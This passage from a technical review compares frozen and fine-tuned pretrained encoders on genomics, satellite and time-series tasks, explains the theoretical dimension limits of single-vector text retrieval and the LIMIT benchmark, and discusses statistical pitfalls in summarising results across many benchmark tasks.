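| Enhancers (2) | 0.480 | 0.471 | 0.493 | 0.499 |
| Promoters (3) | 0.959 | 0.943 | 0.964 | 0.972 |
| Splice sites (3) | 0.978 | 0.698 | 0.942 | 0.984 |
| All 18 | 0.761 | 0.694 | 0.725 | 0.700 |

The histone mark tasks account for about nine tenths of the searched network's lead over Caduceus-PH, the pretrained model with the best average. On those tasks, even the standard Wide ResNet did better than Caduceus-PH. On the other eight tasks, the Nucleotide Transformer always beat the searched network, but by no more than about 0.03. Pretraining therefore seems to help slightly with promoters, enhancers and splicing.

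The searched network has up to 10.5 million weights, far fewer than the Nucleotide Transformer's 500 million but more than Caduceus-PH's 1.9 million.

### What this means for frozen features

Fine-tuning did not fix the pretrained models' poor results on histone marks, so when frozen features fail there, unfreezing the encoder may not be enough, and training a network from scratch is also worth trying. But the result doesn't show how frozen features would have scored, because Xu and colleagues left them out of their main comparison.

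Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) measured this on the same benchmark in *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*. Their best-controlled test compared a frozen DNABERT-2 encoder with the same encoder given small trainable updates to its weights, using the same kind of readout for both. The frozen version scored 94.8 on promoters, against 97.2 with the updates, and 49.6 on the three-class splice task, against 95.3. It did better on enhancers (59.5 against 54.1), and the frozen runs were four to ten times faster.

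Frozen features from four other encoders showed the same pattern. They reached 95% to 100% of published fine-tuned scores on promoters but only 60% to 88% on splice sites. Promoters differ from other DNA in their overall mix of bases and motifs, whereas a splice site depends on a few bases at specific positions.

Frozen features were also far behind on histone marks. For Omni-DNA, a 2025 model, the ten scores average about 0.46 with the encoder frozen and 0.675 after fine-tuning. The searched network's 0.694 is much higher than the frozen average but only slightly higher than the fine-tuned one.

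Datta and colleagues tried several kinds of pooling, including averages weighted by the length of each token's vector, and none closed the gap in splice prediction. However, none of these methods learned its weights from the task labels, and learning them that way recovered small targets in the image tests. An intermediate layer of the Nucleotide Transformer also gave somewhat better splice predictions than the last layer. Some of the missing information is probably still in the frozen encoder, in a form these readouts can't use.

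### Satellite images and time series

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other fields. On nine satellite classification datasets, their searched network averaged 77.9%, compared with 78.8% for the best fine-tuned encoder and 74.0% for a standard Wide ResNet. For time series they used an even simpler method, the autoregressive forecaster, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last L values:

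x̂ₜ₊₁ = α₀ + α₁xₜ + α₂xₜ₋₁ + … + α_L xₜ₋L₊₁.

They chose L, allowing values up to 512, with a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra weights. Standard software usually stops at about five, which is too short to include the same hour yesterday in hourly data. Over 28 forecasting tasks, the tuned forecaster had an average error of 0.551 with at most 513 weights, while the usual automatic method had 0.896. The best pretrained model, TTM, had 0.538, so the paper's introduction slightly overstates the result when it says the forecaster matches or outperforms every openly available pretrained model.

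*Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) later isolated the effect of pretraining by comparing pretrained models with randomly initialised copies of the same architecture. The pretrained models were more accurate in 127 of 183 comparisons and less accurate in 53, with an average gain of 2.58 percentage points. Pretraining on time series helps, but so little that a better-tuned simple method could easily make up the difference.

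### The "comparison echo chamber"

According to Xu and colleagues, many developers compare a new pretrained model only with other pretrained models, which creates a "comparison echo chamber". Each model can improve on the last while all of them perform worse than a method nobody tested. Most of the time-series models were fully compared with only one linear baseline. In genomics, most pretrained models did worse than a standard Wide ResNet on the typical task. Satellite encoders consistently beat such networks, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the encoders' developers having used those networks as baselines.

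The strength of the baseline can even reverse a conclusion. *Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared five frozen encoders with a convolutional network trained on each task. Several frozen encoders beat it on most yeast histone marks, the same kind of task on which the searched network did best, probably because the convolutional network was much weaker than the searched one. For the mark H3K4me3, the best frozen encoder had an AUC of 0.68, while the searched network had an MCC of 0.714, which corresponds to about 86% accuracy with balanced classes. The two studies may have used different selections of the yeast data, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

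One weakness in the case made by Xu and colleagues is that they took the pretrained models' DNA scores from earlier publications. They could not control how carefully those models had been tuned, while they tried 200 settings for each design of their own network. They assumed that developers report the best results they can for their models, which is reasonable for a new model but less so for the models it is compared with. For satellite images they did the fine-tuning themselves, and their results on earlier benchmarks were systematically lower than the published ones, so reusing published scores may have been more generous to the pretrained models.

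A more serious problem is that Xu and colleagues used the original benchmark, and a revised version replaces half of the ten histone marks that produced the lead. Their models also date from 2024 or earlier. Omni-DNA's fine-tuned average on those marks reduces the gap from 0.059 to 0.019, so the result for histone marks may not hold against the best current models.

The search also has to run again for every new task. Xu and colleagues report that the whole procedure never takes substantially more compute than fine-tuning a pretrained model, but fitting a readout to frozen features takes far less than either. The extra effort makes sense for one important task with thousands of labels.

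With only 20% of the training data, two pretrained DNA models overtook the searched network. A fifth of each dataset is still at least 1,100 sequences, so this result is little evidence of how the models would compare in a laboratory with only a few dozen.

### Forty models and one to ten labels

*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested much smaller training sets. It froze 40 DNA models, averaged each model's token vectors and fitted a logistic regression on 100 tasks in 13 categories. The average MCC over all the models was 0.488 with full training data, 0.253 in the 10-shot setting (by the usual convention, ten labels per class) and 0.106 in the 1-shot setting (one label per class). Pretraining on billions of bases evidently does not make most DNA tasks learnable from a handful of examples.

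With one label, scores on promoter tasks fell to 39% of their full-data level, while scores on DNA methylation (another chemical tag), viral sequences and plant RNAs that don't code for proteins fell almost to chance.

The best model also changed with the number of labels in 8 of the 13 categories. On mouse enhancers, Omni-DNA-1B led with full data at 0.675, but with ten labels it scored 0.253 and SPACE led with 0.379. Some of these changes are probably noise, since many of the scores are low. Ledneva and colleagues call one change fragile, where DNABERT-2 took the lead on regulatory regions with an MCC of only 0.216.

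A model's number of weights correlated moderately with its average score (rank correlation 0.57). MutBERT, with 86 million weights, beat a model six times its size by 0.11. Evo-1-131K has 7 billion weights but was among the weakest in several categories, because it was trained on the genomes of bacteria and similar organisms, while most of the tasks concern animals and plants.

The GENEB rankings contain only pretrained models, so they help a user choose among encoders but not decide whether to use a pretrained one at all. Xu and colleagues complained of exactly this problem.

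### Counting short words

The DNA counterpart of a molecular fingerprint is a table of *k-mer* counts, where a k-mer is a run of k bases. For example, ATGATG contains the 3-mers ATG (twice), TGA and GAT. The frequencies of the 4⁶ = 4,096 possible 6-mers form a vector that takes almost no compute to produce but does not record where each 6-mer occurs in the sequence.

Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, used random forests to compare these frequencies with five frozen encoders on 57 datasets. The frequencies beat Evo2 on 52 datasets, DNABERT-2 on 44 and HyenaDNA on 40. Caduceus was about level with the frequencies, losing to them on 26 datasets. Only NTv3, a recent member of the Nucleotide Transformer family with 650 million weights, was clearly better, losing on 13.

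Adding NTv3's embedding to the counts raised the MCC by 0.072 on average, so the embedding contained information that the forest could not get from the counts alone. To test whether this information was the order of the bases, Civale and colleagues shuffled each sequence while preserving its 6-mer counts. After they refitted a linear readout, NTv3's MCC fell by 0.079 and DNABERT-2's by only 0.013. Adding embeddings from DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA or Evo2 to the counts lowered the average score. This may be partly because a forest samples columns at random, which also caused problems when researchers combined molecular embeddings with fingerprints.

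Frozen features can do very well when pretraining matches the task. *BarcodeBERT* describes a model for *DNA barcodes*, short standard stretches of DNA that biologists use to identify species. A linear readout of its frozen features nearly matched the 99.7% accuracy of BLAST, a program that searches a reference collection for similar sequences. Other DNA models needed fine-tuning to get that close. But BLAST was better at placing species in the right genus by their nearest neighbour, at 83.9% against BarcodeBERT's 78.5%.

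### When pooling matters more than the model

Feng and colleagues compared three kinds of pooling. With each model's special summary token, the average AUC over 52 datasets ranged from 0.708 for the worst model to 0.799 for the best. With plain averaging, the range was 0.795 to 0.822, so the worst model did about as well as the best one had with its summary token. Averaging reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 0.091 to 0.027, which means most of the difference measured with summary tokens came from the tokens rather than the encoders.

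Averaging works well here because many of these tasks depend on motifs spread over the whole sequence, whereas a small lesion occupies only part of a scan. But on 54 of the same datasets, Civale and colleagues found that DNABERT-2's summary token beat averaging by 0.035 in MCC, while Feng and colleagues found that averaging was better for that model. In Civale and colleagues' comparison, changing the model made a much larger difference than changing the pooling for any one model. With averaging, the mean MCC ranged from 0.245 for Evo2 to 0.602 for NTv3. Pooling is more likely to determine the ranking when the encoders are of similar quality.

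### Infrastructure from satellite images

Pretraining can also reduce the number of labels a task needs. In *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) classified ten kinds of infrastructure, such as airports, substations and data centres, in satellite images 600 metres across. Their supervised baseline, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on all the labels, had a macro F1 of 0.392. Four fine-tuned encoders beat it with 30% of the labels. The best was a DINOv3 with 300 million weights, which scored 0.525 even though it was pretrained on ordinary photographs. The other three scored between 0.444 and 0.499.

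The baseline was easy to beat by the standards of Xu and colleagues, whose search improved a standard network by almost four points on satellite images. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, far fewer than the encoders, and was trained for only 25 epochs. The pretraining data for two of the four encoders also included most of these kinds of infrastructure. This overlap can't explain DINOv3's result, and tuning the baseline might not remove DINOv3's large margin of 0.133 with less than a third of the labels.

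With all the labels, every linear probe on frozen features scored below the baseline, including the one on AlphaEarth's vectors. The best probe, on DINOv3, scored 0.376. But when Guthrie and colleagues cut the labels to 30%, the DINOv3 probe outperformed the small network trained from scratch, scoring 0.346 against 0.287 for the ResNet-18.

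## Text search: a proven limit on one vector per document

A search engine embeds its documents in advance and stores the vectors. When a user types a query, an encoder turns it into a vector u of the same dimension, and the engine returns the k documents whose vectors v have the highest dot products u · v. The query vector plays the same role as the weights of a linear probe, which are fitted to labels. The engine can't train a probe for a query that nobody has asked yet, so the encoder has to produce the vector from a few words.

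Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that vectors of a fixed length cannot rank every possible set of documents above the rest by a clear margin. They also built LIMIT, a simple test on which leading encoders did very badly. Work from 2026 confirms that such a limit exists but indicates that it doesn't explain the failures on LIMIT, which needs only short vectors. Storing several vectors per document helps a great deal.

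### One encoder on many kinds of task

The usual test for text encoders is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, introduced in *MTEB* (2022). It covers eight kinds of task, including search, classification and clustering, with up to 15 datasets each. None of the more than 30 models in the first comparison was best on every task.

*MMTEB* (2025) extended the collection to more than 500 tasks in over 1,000 languages. To reduce computation, it shrank the document collections for search but kept wrong answers that are hard to rule out. Encoders built on language models with 7 billion weights scored highest in English, while smaller ones did better across many languages and in languages with little available text.

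The original leaderboard ranked encoders by their average score over all datasets, so a task type with 15 datasets counted 15 times as much as a type with one. The multilingual leaderboard uses a Borda count, which gives an encoder a point for every other encoder it outscores on each task. This avoids averaging scores on different scales but ignores by how much one encoder outscores another.

High scores on the search tasks may overstate how well encoders handle new queries. The first version of the benchmark included BEIR, an older collection of search datasets, and Weller and colleagues note that researchers have often said encoders overfit it. Developers can cause this by training on similar public data and keeping whichever version of a model scores best, even without leaked labels like those in CLAMP's pretraining.

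### Four documents on a circle

Suppose four documents have unit vectors A, B, C and D, in that order around a circle. The dot product of two unit vectors depends only on the angle between them, so the documents that score above any threshold lie on an arc centred on the query. If an arc contains exactly two documents, they must be neighbours. A query can therefore return the pairs AB, BC, CD and DA, but never AC or BD, however the four vectors are spaced. With 46 documents on the circle, queries can return only 46 of the 1,035 pairs.

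With a third dimension, queries can return all six pairs of four documents. The document vectors sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and each query points halfway between the two documents it should return. Those two score 0.58 and the others score −0.58, a gap of 1.15.

### The theorem and its margin

A *relevance matrix* has a row for each query and a column for each document. An entry is 1 if the document is relevant to the query and 0 otherwise. Weller and colleagues consider the case where every set of k documents out of n is the right answer to some query. The matrix then has C(n, k) rows, the number of such sets.

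In the latest version of the theorem, all vectors have length one, and every relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

The proof works out how many queries fit into the space. Take two queries u and u′ with different answers. Some document v is relevant only to u, and some document v′ only to u′. The first query scores v at least 2γ above v′, and the second does the reverse, so

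(u − u′) · (v − v′) ≥ 4γ.

Since v and v′ are at most 2 apart, u and u′ must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume is proportional to the d-th power of the radius, so there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ queries.

With γ = 0.1, a million documents need vectors of at least 12 dimensions to make every pair retrievable, and at least 52 to make every set of ten retrievable. Most encoders have hundreds or thousands. Weller and colleagues also list much higher bounds, such as 4,257 dimensions to make every set of 1,000 out of ten million documents retrievable, which is more than the 4,096 of the largest encoders they tested.

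But in that case no number of dimensions would be enough. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, showed that the gap between relevant and irrelevant scores can be at most

n / √(k(n − 1)(n − k)),

which is about 1/√k for a large collection. The tetrahedron reaches this maximum. For k = 1,000 the maximum is about 0.03, while γ = 0.1 requires a gap of 0.2. If we use the largest possible gap instead, the bound falls from 4,257 to about 2,450 dimensions.

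The theorem gives only a minimum, so more dimensions may be necessary. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proved that a margin of the best possible order, 1/√k, requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). This is about log k times the earlier bound, but the requirement still grows slowly with the size of the collection. Going from a million documents to a billion raises it by about half for pairs (k = 2), which helps to explain how vectors of about 1,000 numbers can serve huge collections.

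### Why the first bound was weaker

The first version of the theorem had no margin and used *sign rank* instead. The sign rank here is the lowest rank of any real matrix that is positive where the relevance matrix has a 1 and negative where it has a 0. A table of dot products between d-dimensional vectors has rank at most d, and subtracting a cutoff score for each query raises the rank by at most one. Separating relevant from irrelevant documents therefore requires d to be at least the sign rank minus one.

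This bound is correct but much weaker, because the sign rank is at most 2k + 1 however many documents there are. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, explain why with a construction from earlier mathematics. For pairs, number the documents and give document x the vector (1, x, x², x³, x⁴). A query for documents 3 and 7 then consists of the coefficients of

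−(x − 2.5)(x − 3.5)(x − 6.5)(x − 7.5).

Its dot product with a document's vector is the value of this polynomial at x, which is about 3.9 for documents 3 and 7 and negative for all the others. Five dimensions are therefore enough to retrieve any pair of documents from a collection of any size.

The construction needs far too much precision to be practical. When the vectors are scaled to length one, relevant and irrelevant documents get almost equal scores. For 50,000 documents, the margin between these scores that Bangachev and colleagues could guarantee is below 10⁻²⁰, while 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits. Requiring a realistic margin rules out such solutions, which is why the newer bound depends on n as well as k.

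### Vectors optimised without an encoder

Weller and colleagues next tested whether training could find vectors that make every pair of documents retrievable. They adjusted the document and query vectors directly, without an encoder or text, and added documents until training failed. It failed at about 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 99 with 18 and 460 with 40. A cubic curve fitted to the results predicts a limit of 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, but this is a long extrapolation from tests with at most 45 dimensions.

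The curve also depends heavily on the loss. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, which for each query is

−log [Σ exp(s/τ) over relevant documents / Σ exp(s/τ) over all documents],

where s is a document's score and τ is a constant. If one relevant document scores very high, this loss can be small even though the other ranks low. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query and document as a separate yes-or-no question. Training then succeeded with close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents.

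The cubic curve therefore describes training with InfoNCE and doesn't establish a geometric limit. It may still be relevant to real encoders, since Weller and colleagues report that text researchers almost never use sigmoid losses because those losses perform worse.

### LIMIT

LIMIT is a plain-English version of the problem of retrieving every pair. Each of its 50,000 documents describes an invented person who likes just under 50 things, such as Hawaiian pizza or sports cars. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two people do. All the right answers come from the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly all of their 1,035 pairs. A smaller version contains only the documents about these 46 people.

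The table shows percentage recall within the top results, with each encoder's full vector. The last column gives the encoders' average scores on BEIR.

| Model | Top 2 of 46 documents | Top 100 of 50,000 documents | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 54.3 | 18.9 | 56.4 |
| GritLM | 38.4 | 12.9 | 57.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 33.7 | 10.0 | 62.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 29.5 | 8.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 19.0 | 4.8 | 62.8 |
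| Snowflake Arctic | 19.4 | 3.3 | 55.2 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, several vectors | 83.5 | 54.8 | – |
| BM25, keyword search | 97.8 | 93.6 | – |

Qwen3 has the highest BEIR score but nearly the lowest recall on LIMIT, so a high score on BEIR does not ensure good results on LIMIT. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It does well on LIMIT because the queries repeat the documents' words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in the small version of LIMIT with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%.

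Retrieval improved with longer vectors. Promptriever's recall in the top 100 rose from 0.6% using only the first 128 numbers of its vector to 18.9% using all 4,096. Weller and colleagues see this as evidence that dimension limits performance, but shortening a vector also discards the information the encoder stored in the removed numbers.

Five dimensions are enough for LIMIT in principle, and the freely optimised vectors could handle 46 documents with 12 dimensions. An encoder with 4,096 dimensions could also solve it easily, and with a usable margin, by reserving one dimension for each of the dataset's 1,850 different likes, much as keyword search reserves one for each word. A document with 48 likes would then score 1/√48, or 0.14, on a query for any of them and 0 on every other query.

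Researchers disagree about why encoders don't find such a solution. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned one on similar queries about other likes, and its recall in the top ten reached only 2.8%. They concluded that unfamiliar text was not the problem. Archish S and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after training a small Qwen3 encoder on some of LIMIT's own queries and testing it on the rest. Recall rose from about 1% to 40% in the top ten and was 100% in the top 50.

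Those last figures overstate what the encoder learned. A model that only learned to rank the same 46 people first, in random order, would have a recall of 100% in the top 50 and 22% in the top ten. The encoder did better than this in the top ten, but its perfect recall in the top 50 is no evidence that it learned what the queries mean. In a similar test in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a larger Qwen3 answered the training queries perfectly but had a recall of 6.8% in the top two on new queries, where the same kind of shortcut would give 4.3%.

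Fine-tuning also made the encoder worse at ordinary search. In the experiment by Archish S and colleagues, its recall in the top 100 results on MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, fell from 63% to 38%.

### Several vectors per document

The theorem covers a single fixed vector per document, scored with a dot product. *Multi-vector* models such as ColBERT avoid this limit by keeping a vector for every token, the word or piece of a word that the model processes. Their score is

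Σ_q max_p (q · p),

where q runs over the query's vectors and p over the document's. Each part of the query looks for its best match in the document, and the score adds up these matches. A person's taste for pizza therefore doesn't have to share one vector with 47 other likes, much as a readout with access to patch vectors can find a lesion that averaging would hide.

After fine-tuning on LIMIT, GTE-ModernColBERT found every answer to the held-out queries, and its recall on MS MARCO fell only from 83% to 82%. Archish S and colleagues made a version of LIMIT in which every like is a single token and similar likes are rare. On this version, the multi-vector model's recall in the top two was 97% without fine-tuning, compared with 2% for the small Qwen3. The main drawback of using multiple vectors is storage. At 128 numbers per token, a LIMIT document of about 100 tokens takes 12,800 numbers,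 three times as many as the longest single vectors in the table.

Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that the size advantage of multi-vector representations over single vectors can be exponential. Each query in their proof has m conditions, and a document can meet each condition in many ways. To rank all relevant documents above the rest, single vectors need a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with m, while the total size of the multi-vector representation grows only as m⁶. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* had already given a lower bound on the number of dimensions single vectors need to approximate multi-vector scores.

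But ranking documents is easier than reproducing their scores, and Agarwal and colleagues showed that fairly short single vectors can rank the documents correctly in that earlier paper's example.

They also built ANDOR, a shopping benchmark with 50,000 products. A typical query combines seven to nine requirements, such as being black, cream or brown, made of denim or satin, and suitable for the office or the beach. Jina Embeddings v4 can produce either one vector or many from the same network, so the comparison is well controlled. After they fine-tuned both outputs together, the multi-vector output had about twice the single vector's recall in the top two results and 62% higher recall in the top 100.

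Each test query has exactly two matching products, so five dimensions would in principle be enough for the test set, as they are for LIMIT. The proof therefore doesn't directly explain this gap, which is better evidence that multi-vector models learn such queries more easily.

### Reading the query and document together

The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that takes the query and the document together as input, because the model doesn't have to summarise the document before it receives the query. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, and it answered every query correctly.

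Joint reading takes too much computation for a large collection because the model has to process the documents again for each new query. Search engines therefore use it to reorder a short list from a faster method, and it can't recover a document that the faster method missed. VentureBeat recommends that developers combine embeddings with keyword search, which makes such misses less likely.

### Whether ordinary searches need so many combinations

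Some real searches may need almost every pair of documents to be a possible result. VentureBeat gives the example of searching for pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that are relevant to a set of edited lines. For almost any two pull requests, some edit could make both relevant. Logical operators have a similar effect, since a user can join any two topics with "or".

Weller and colleagues note that existing benchmarks test very few combinations of documents. QUEST, for example, has 3,357 queries and 325,000 documents, from which about 10⁹² different sets of 20 could be drawn. Nearly all of those sets are unrelated documents that nobody would want together, so we can learn little from that number about what people search for. LIMIT scores 28.5 on their own measure of how much the answers to different queries overlap, while four ordinary datasets score between 0 and 0.6.

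Evidence from product search suggests that the number of dimensions in a vector can matter in practice. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 40.2% of 500 failed searches to vectors with too few dimensions. The easiest queries needed 32 dimensions and the hardest needed 256. However, the failures were attributed by manual analysis, which makes it hard to tell whether a vector has too few dimensions or the encoder uses them poorly.

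Wikum and colleagues separated these two explanations on 20 datasets from LIMIT, BEIR and BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that require reasoning. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for the best vector for each query. Searching with these vectors gave a recall of at least 95% on nearly all the datasets, even with the small encoder DistilBERT. The main exception was a COVID-19 dataset where a typical query has 529 relevant documents. With real query encoders, recall was rarely above 50% and often below 25%.

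This is strong evidence that dimension isn't the main obstacle on these datasets, but it doesn't show that the document vectors are good, because random vectors would often pass this test too. Suppose 100,000 documents have random 768-dimensional vectors, and a query has five relevant documents. The scaled sum of those five vectors has a dot product of about 0.45 with each of them, while the highest score among the other documents is typically about 0.16. The test shows only that a suitable query vector exists, and an encoder still has to produce it from the query's text.

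Fine-tuning did not teach the encoders to do that. On BRIGHT, DistilBERT's recall was 96% on the training queries and 15% on new ones, while the larger Qwen3 encoder's recall was 98% and 25%. Wikum and colleagues also built an artificial search task. A small network could produce perfect query vectors for it, but any method that learns only from averages over the training data would need exponentially many steps to beat guessing. Real searches may be nothing like that task, and the researchers acknowledge that a different training set-up might narrow the gap on BRIGHT.

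## Reporting a comparison across many tasks

Most comparisons of frozen features summarize their results in a single number, such as AlphaEarth's average error reduction, CheMeleon's share of wins or the Borda count on the text leaderboard. Different summaries of the same scores can make different methods look better. The choice of baseline can matter even more. In one comparison across seven kinds of data, tuning the baseline cut an apparent gain from about 41 points to 19.

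### Averages, win counts and ratios

Suppose method A is one point more accurate than method B on nine tasks and ten points less accurate on a tenth. B's average accuracy is 0.1 points higher, but a sign test, which uses only the number of wins, favours A with a p-value of 0.02.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* as a compromise for comparing two methods. The test ranks the tasks from smallest to largest difference, regardless of which method won, and adds up the ranks of each method's wins. Here the nine small differences share ranks 1 to 9, so each counts as 5 and A's total is 45. B's one large win has rank 10, so it counts twice as much as a small win instead of ten times as much. The p-value is 0.09. A still looks better, but the evidence is much weaker than the win count suggests.

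Averaging scores across tasks is appropriate if a point of accuracy is worth the same on every task, as it might be when each task is to diagnose the same disease at a different hospital. An average makes little sense when the scores measure different things, such as error in metres on one task and the percentage of correct labels on another.

Win counts avoid that problem but need many tasks. According to Demšar's table for the sign test, a method must win 9 of 10 datasets, or 18 of 25, to be significantly better at the 5% level. The procedure splits ties evenly between the two methods and drops one tie if their number is odd. CheMeleon's 12 wins, 11 ties and 2 losses against the ECFP fingerprint therefore become 17 wins out of 24, one short of the 18 required.

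Demšar argues against counting only the wins that are statistically significant on their own, as some researchers do. In his extreme example, A beats B on all of 1,000 independent datasets, always by an insignificant margin. Luck is a very poor explanation for that result, yet A would have no wins under this count.

Averaging ratios of errors can also mislead, because the result depends on whose error is the denominator. Suppose A has an error of 20% on one task and 10% on another, while B has 10% and 20%. A's error divided by B's is 2 on the first task and 0.5 on the second, which averages 1.25, so A looks 25% worse. Dividing B's error by A's gives 0.5 and 2, which also averages 1.25, so B looks 25% worse.

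The geometric mean, √(2 × 0.5) = 1, correctly shows a tie. For N tasks with errors aᵢ and bᵢ, it is

exp[(1/N) Σ (ln aᵢ − ln bᵢ)],

so swapping the methods only turns the result into its reciprocal. Demšar doubts that this helps much, because it is still an average, only of logarithms. It also treats a rise in error from 1% to 2% as equal to one from 20% to 40%, which few users would accept.

### How a third method can reverse a ranking

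Averaging each method's rank seems to avoid these problems of scale, but adding a third method can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose A beats B on three of five tasks and loses on the other two, giving average ranks of 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B. If someone adds a method C that comes last on the first three tasks and falls between B and A on the other two, A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, which puts B ahead.

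| Method | Rank on tasks 1–3 | Rank on tasks 4–5 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before adding C | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B, before adding C | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| A, after adding C | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B, after adding C | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now has the better mean rank, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B on three tasks. Borda counts and average win rates put methods in the same order as mean ranks, so they share this weakness.

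Adding a model to a ranking can also reverse the order of two others in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models on 57 exam subjects by combining their accuracy, speed and answer length. Such a reversal occurred in 44 of the subjects. In world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, even though Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked.

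In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) took the top fifth of the models on 11 leaderboards for code, text and image generation and searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would change their order most. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model could move by half the length of the list or more. Ordinary additions would usually change the order less, but a developer who chooses the competitors for a new encoder has some of the same freedom to influence the ranking.

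No formula based only on ranks can remove the problem completely. Zhang and Hardt adapt the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no such formula can meet all four of these conditions: it ranks the models for every possible set of results, it places one model above another if that model does better on every task, it doesn't let a single task determine the whole ranking, and it orders any two models without regard to the others.

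Comparing two models by which one wins on a majority of measures gives a result that doesn't depend on the other models in the list, but the results across pairs can form a cycle. On formal logic, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

Studies of frozen features can mostly avoid this difficulty by reporting each encoder's wins, ties and losses against one fixed baseline. Users rarely need a complete ranking; they want to know whether an encoder is better than the method they already use. Each significance test should also use only the encoder and the baseline. Demšar recommended tests based on mean ranks for comparing more than two methods, but Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, objected that the result for two algorithms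 then depends on which others are included.

### Choosing the best score on the test set

Suppose three readouts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 200 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. The highest of three independent normal values is on average 0.85 standard errors above the true mean, so reporting only the best readout overstates accuracy by about 2.4 points. With 12 combinations of readouts and settings, the overstatement is about 4.6 points.

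Readouts tested on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If their scores have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve the 2.4 points to 1.2. The inflation also shrinks with a larger test set, and is a tenth as large with 20,000 examples as with 200. Researchers can avoid the inflation altogether by choosing the readout on validation data and then using the test set once.

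Selecting among encoders has the same effect. Praski and colleagues kept the version of each model that ranked highest on their 25 datasets, which favours models with several versions. Of 24 networks, they rated only CheMeleon above ECFP, so some of its lead could be luck. When they compared the two again on datasets from outside the benchmark, neither was clearly better. They recommend trying both on a new project, which seems right given how small the original lead was.

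A field can also select on a test set without anyone intending it. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Benchmark Lottery* that researchers copy settings and pretrained weights from earlier papers, which reported their best results on the same test data. The evidence from image classification is reassuring, however. When other researchers collected new ImageNet test images, accuracy fell but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Small test sets in medicine or chemistry deserve more suspicion because chance differences between methods are larger there.

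### Which tasks, and how many independent ones

The sign test and the Wilcoxon test both assume that the datasets are independent. Tasks often share inputs, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent tasks would. Among the 19 tasks of VTAB, an image benchmark from 2019, two use the same pictures of simple shapes, one to count the objects and the other to estimate their distance. Two other pairs of tasks each share their images, so the 19 tasks come from 16 collections.

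If the difference between two methods has a correlation of ρ between any two of n tasks, the average difference is only as reliable as one from

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent tasks. Ten tasks with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.8 independent ones. An encoder that happens to suit one set of images, cells or places can win all the tasks built on it.

Averaging scores within each family of tasks before averaging across families prevents a large family from dominating. Ten of the 18 DNA tasks in the study by Xu and colleagues concerned histone marks, and their searched network led the pretrained model Caduceus-PH by 0.036 overall. If histone marks, enhancers, promoters and splice sites each count for a quarter, the lead falls to about 0.02, so its size depends on how many histone mark tasks the benchmark includes.

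In other cases, the choice of tasks changes which model ranks first. Dehghani and colleagues recalculated the results of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first. On VTAB, the best of 32 models was not the same for natural photographs, specialised images and tasks about the structure of a scene. The ranking on a single task had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative.

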